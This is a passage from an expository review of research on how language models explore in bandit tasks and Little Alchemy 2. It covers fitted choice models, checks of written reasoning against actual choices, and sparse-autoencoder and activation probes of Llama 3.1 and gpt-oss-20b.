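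The fits are therefore good evidence that, in short tasks, reasoning makes a given model more likely to try an arm it has little data on. They are much weaker evidence that a model runs UCB or Thompson sampling.

### Separating beliefs from actions

A choice model also has to assume what the agent believes. If the agent misreads its history, its choices may look random even though they are consistent with its beliefs. Guiomar and colleagues reduced this problem in their four-button task by having players name the biased button at the end, which gives separate evidence about their beliefs.

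The fitted model includes a memory parameter that can give more weight to early or recent evidence. Other parameters measure how closely choices follow beliefs, the tendency to repeat the last choice, and fixed preferences for certain buttons. For all 38 agents, the model predicted held-out choices better than the agent's overall choice frequencies did. The fitting procedure also recovered the known parameters of simulated agents. With extended reasoning, agents weighted all evidence more equally and were generally less inclined to repeat their last choice. How closely their sampling choices followed their beliefs changed much less.

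People and models with extended reasoning reached similar success rates in different ways. Compared with the best possible play, people lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of buttons and 5.8 through their final answers, while the models lost 5.1 and 2.9. Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments, performed near chance, so training on human decisions did not give it the human strategy here.

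*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) similarly divides regret into an exploration part, due to missing information, and an exploitation part, due to poor use of the information found. Except for Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the models it tested explored no better than a random agent. In one setting, Mistral Large had a regret of 0.33, of which only 0.07 came from exploration. A choice model fitted to such an agent would have to account for mistakes that have little to do with exploration.

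### Checking written reasoning against the choice

If a model writes down a formula, an experimenter can calculate which arm the formula favours and check whether the model chose it. Results have varied between agents. The UCB-matching Qwen agent wrote a formula that predicted its choices better than standard UCB did. Gemma 2 27B listed usable UCB values but often pulled a different arm, and another Qwen agent often ignored its own scores when the rewards were negative.

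These cases suggest that a written formula predicts the choice best when the numbers resemble those in training and the model only has to name the largest one, and poorly when the model has trouble comparing the results, as Gemma did with infinite values. On ordinary histories, even a good match is weak evidence of the model's strategy, because greedy choice would often match the formula too. The useful histories are again those where the formula favours an arm other than the leader.

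An experimenter could also change one score in the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the choice follows the altered score, the model is using the text. If not, the calculation may be a rationalization of a choice the model reached another way. Guiomar and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which reasoning text differed from the process that produced the answer.

Reasoning without a formula is harder to check. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had models play *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which the player combines two elements to discover new ones. In one turn, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a long review of combinations that had already failed, then chose city and water, hoping for a port or harbour. Pan and colleagues found that only the last sentence of its reasoning helped to explain the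 choice.

Longer reasoning does not mean better exploration either. In the task of Guiomar and colleagues, the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each button press but only 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer, although extended reasoning generally helped more with the final answer than with the button presses.

### Looking for uncertainty inside Llama 3.1

Pan and colleagues also searched for exploration signals in a model's activations. Their task, *Little Alchemy 2*, has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. Each pair always gives the same result, so there is no need to retry one, and the difficulty is choosing which pairs to try.

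The researchers described each element by two numbers. The first is its uncertainty,

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}}$$

where T is the number of trials and $t_e$ the number of times the player has chosen the element. This is almost the same as UCB's bonus. The second, empowerment, estimates how many further discoveries an element makes possible. "Human" scores higher than "alien", for example, because it leads to 83 new elements instead of one.

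Within 500 trials, people discovered 42 elements on average, Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25, GPT-4o 35 and o1 177. A regression of the choices on uncertainty and empowerment gave most models an empowerment weight near zero, while o1's was higher than people's. A higher temperature raised the uncertainty weight but not the empowerment weight. Random choice could also raise the uncertainty weight, since it leads to more use of neglected elements, just as it raised φ for epsilon-greedy.

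To find out whether Llama 3.1 70B represented empowerment, Pan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer. This is a small network that re-expresses the layer's activations using units that are easier to interpret because only a few are active at a time. The unit that correlated most strongly with uncertainty was in layer 2, with a correlation of 0.73, and the one that correlated most strongly with empowerment was in layer 72 of 80, with a correlation of 0.55. The unit that best predicted whether the model would choose an element was in layer 1.

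Pan and colleagues infer that the model decides before it has processed empowerment, so it "thinks too fast". But the correlations could arise without an early decision. Uncertainty depends only on the trial number and on how often the model has chosen an element, and an early layer may detect the latter from how often the word occurs in the prompt. If the model tends to choose rarely used elements, that signal will predict the choice whichever layer determines it. The model also produces its answer only after the last layer, so information from layer 72 can still affect it.

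The researchers then set the selected units to zero. Without the empowerment unit, the model's empowerment weight fell even further, which is some evidence that the unit affects the choice. Zeroing a random unit in the same layer would show whether the effect is specific to this one. Without the uncertainty unit, most of the model's moves were invalid, leaving too few valid ones for the regression. The unit evidently matters for making valid moves, but this test cannot show whether it controls exploration. Smaller changes in either direction also hurt performance, so the researchers did not find a way to improve exploration by adjusting these units.

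### Following a choice through gpt-oss-20b

Guiomar and colleagues began instead with a prediction from their choice model. In one game, the evidence favours button C until about round 11 and then button A. The fitted parameters predict that gpt-oss-20b will switch to A at high reasoning effort but stay with C at low effort.

The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of its reasoning in each round, over 50 games at each level of effort. A linear regression on the activations predicted the chosen button well, with an R² above 0.8. A regression trained at one level of effort failed at the other, so the model seems to encode its choices differently in the two conditions. For each button, the researchers also averaged the activations from the rounds in which the model chose it. In the example game with high effort, the activation stopped being closest to the average for C in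 round 12 and stayed closest to the average for A from round 14. With low effort, it remained near the average for C throughout.

The match with the prediction is encouraging, but it concerns a single game. The recording also comes from the last five tokens of the reasoning, when the model may already have named its choice. Activations that group by chosen button show that the choice is present at that point, but not that the model holds a separate estimate of how likely each button is, or how uncertain it is. Guiomar and colleagues call the result correlational and suggest interventions as the next step. A stronger test would check whether the activations follow the most likely button or the chosen one in rounds where the two differ.

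### Absent, or present but not elicited

A model may fail to explore because it lacks the ability or because a given prompt doesn't elicit it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that their results, in which GPT-4 succeeded with only one carefully prepared prompt, are consistent with both explanations.

Transformers, the type of network behind these language models, can learn to explore if they are trained on suitable data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2023), among others, who trained transformers on the records of reinforcement-learning agents or on expert demonstrations from related tasks. These networks learned to use the history in their input to explore. The training is expensive and may work only for similar tasks, and these results leave open what a model learns from ordinary text.

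The best evidence that a model has an ability it isn't using comes from prompts that add no information about the solution. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to think out loud tells it nothing about bandits, yet its fitted chance of trying the new arm rose from 48% to 92% with no change to its weights. Improvement after a hint to explore is weaker evidence, because the hint supplies part of the strategy, and a prompt with finished UCB scores supplies nearly all of it. By this standard, several models could already direct their exploration in a short task but often did not.

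Other failures persisted despite prompting. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a prompt with a chain of thought, self-reflection and an explicit strategy for *Little Alchemy 2*. It found 43 elements instead of 35, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had only a few runs and could have missed a real improvement, but GPT-4o still scored far below o1. In Guiomar and colleagues' task, every model was still worse than people at choosing buttons, even with extended reasoning.

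Neither reading has to hold for exploration as a whole. Trying an unfamiliar arm once is easier than returning to a familiar one after bad luck, and the evidence for an unused ability mostly concerns the easier skill. Fine-tuning cannot show whether a model already had the ability, since a model that improves after training may have learned something new or may be using an old ability more reliably. A more informative experiment would give one model the same constructed histories with a range of prompts, none of which states a strategy or supplies statistics. If under some of those prompts the model both returned to a neglected arm when UCB would and stayed with the leading arm when UCB would, the ability must already be in its weights.

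Explanations of these failures are still hypotheses. Binz and Schulz believe that GPT-3 lacked directed exploration because it learned passively from text, whereas people learn by asking questions and acting. They suggest that its preference for familiar options came partly from learning to predict words, since a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again. Pan and colleagues suspect that generating text one token at a time leads to premature decisions. But o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also generate text this way, and o1 discovered four times as many elements as people did, while DeepSeek-R1 came close to matching them. Testing the same model on the same histories after each stage of training would show when a preference for familiar options appears and whether later training removes it.
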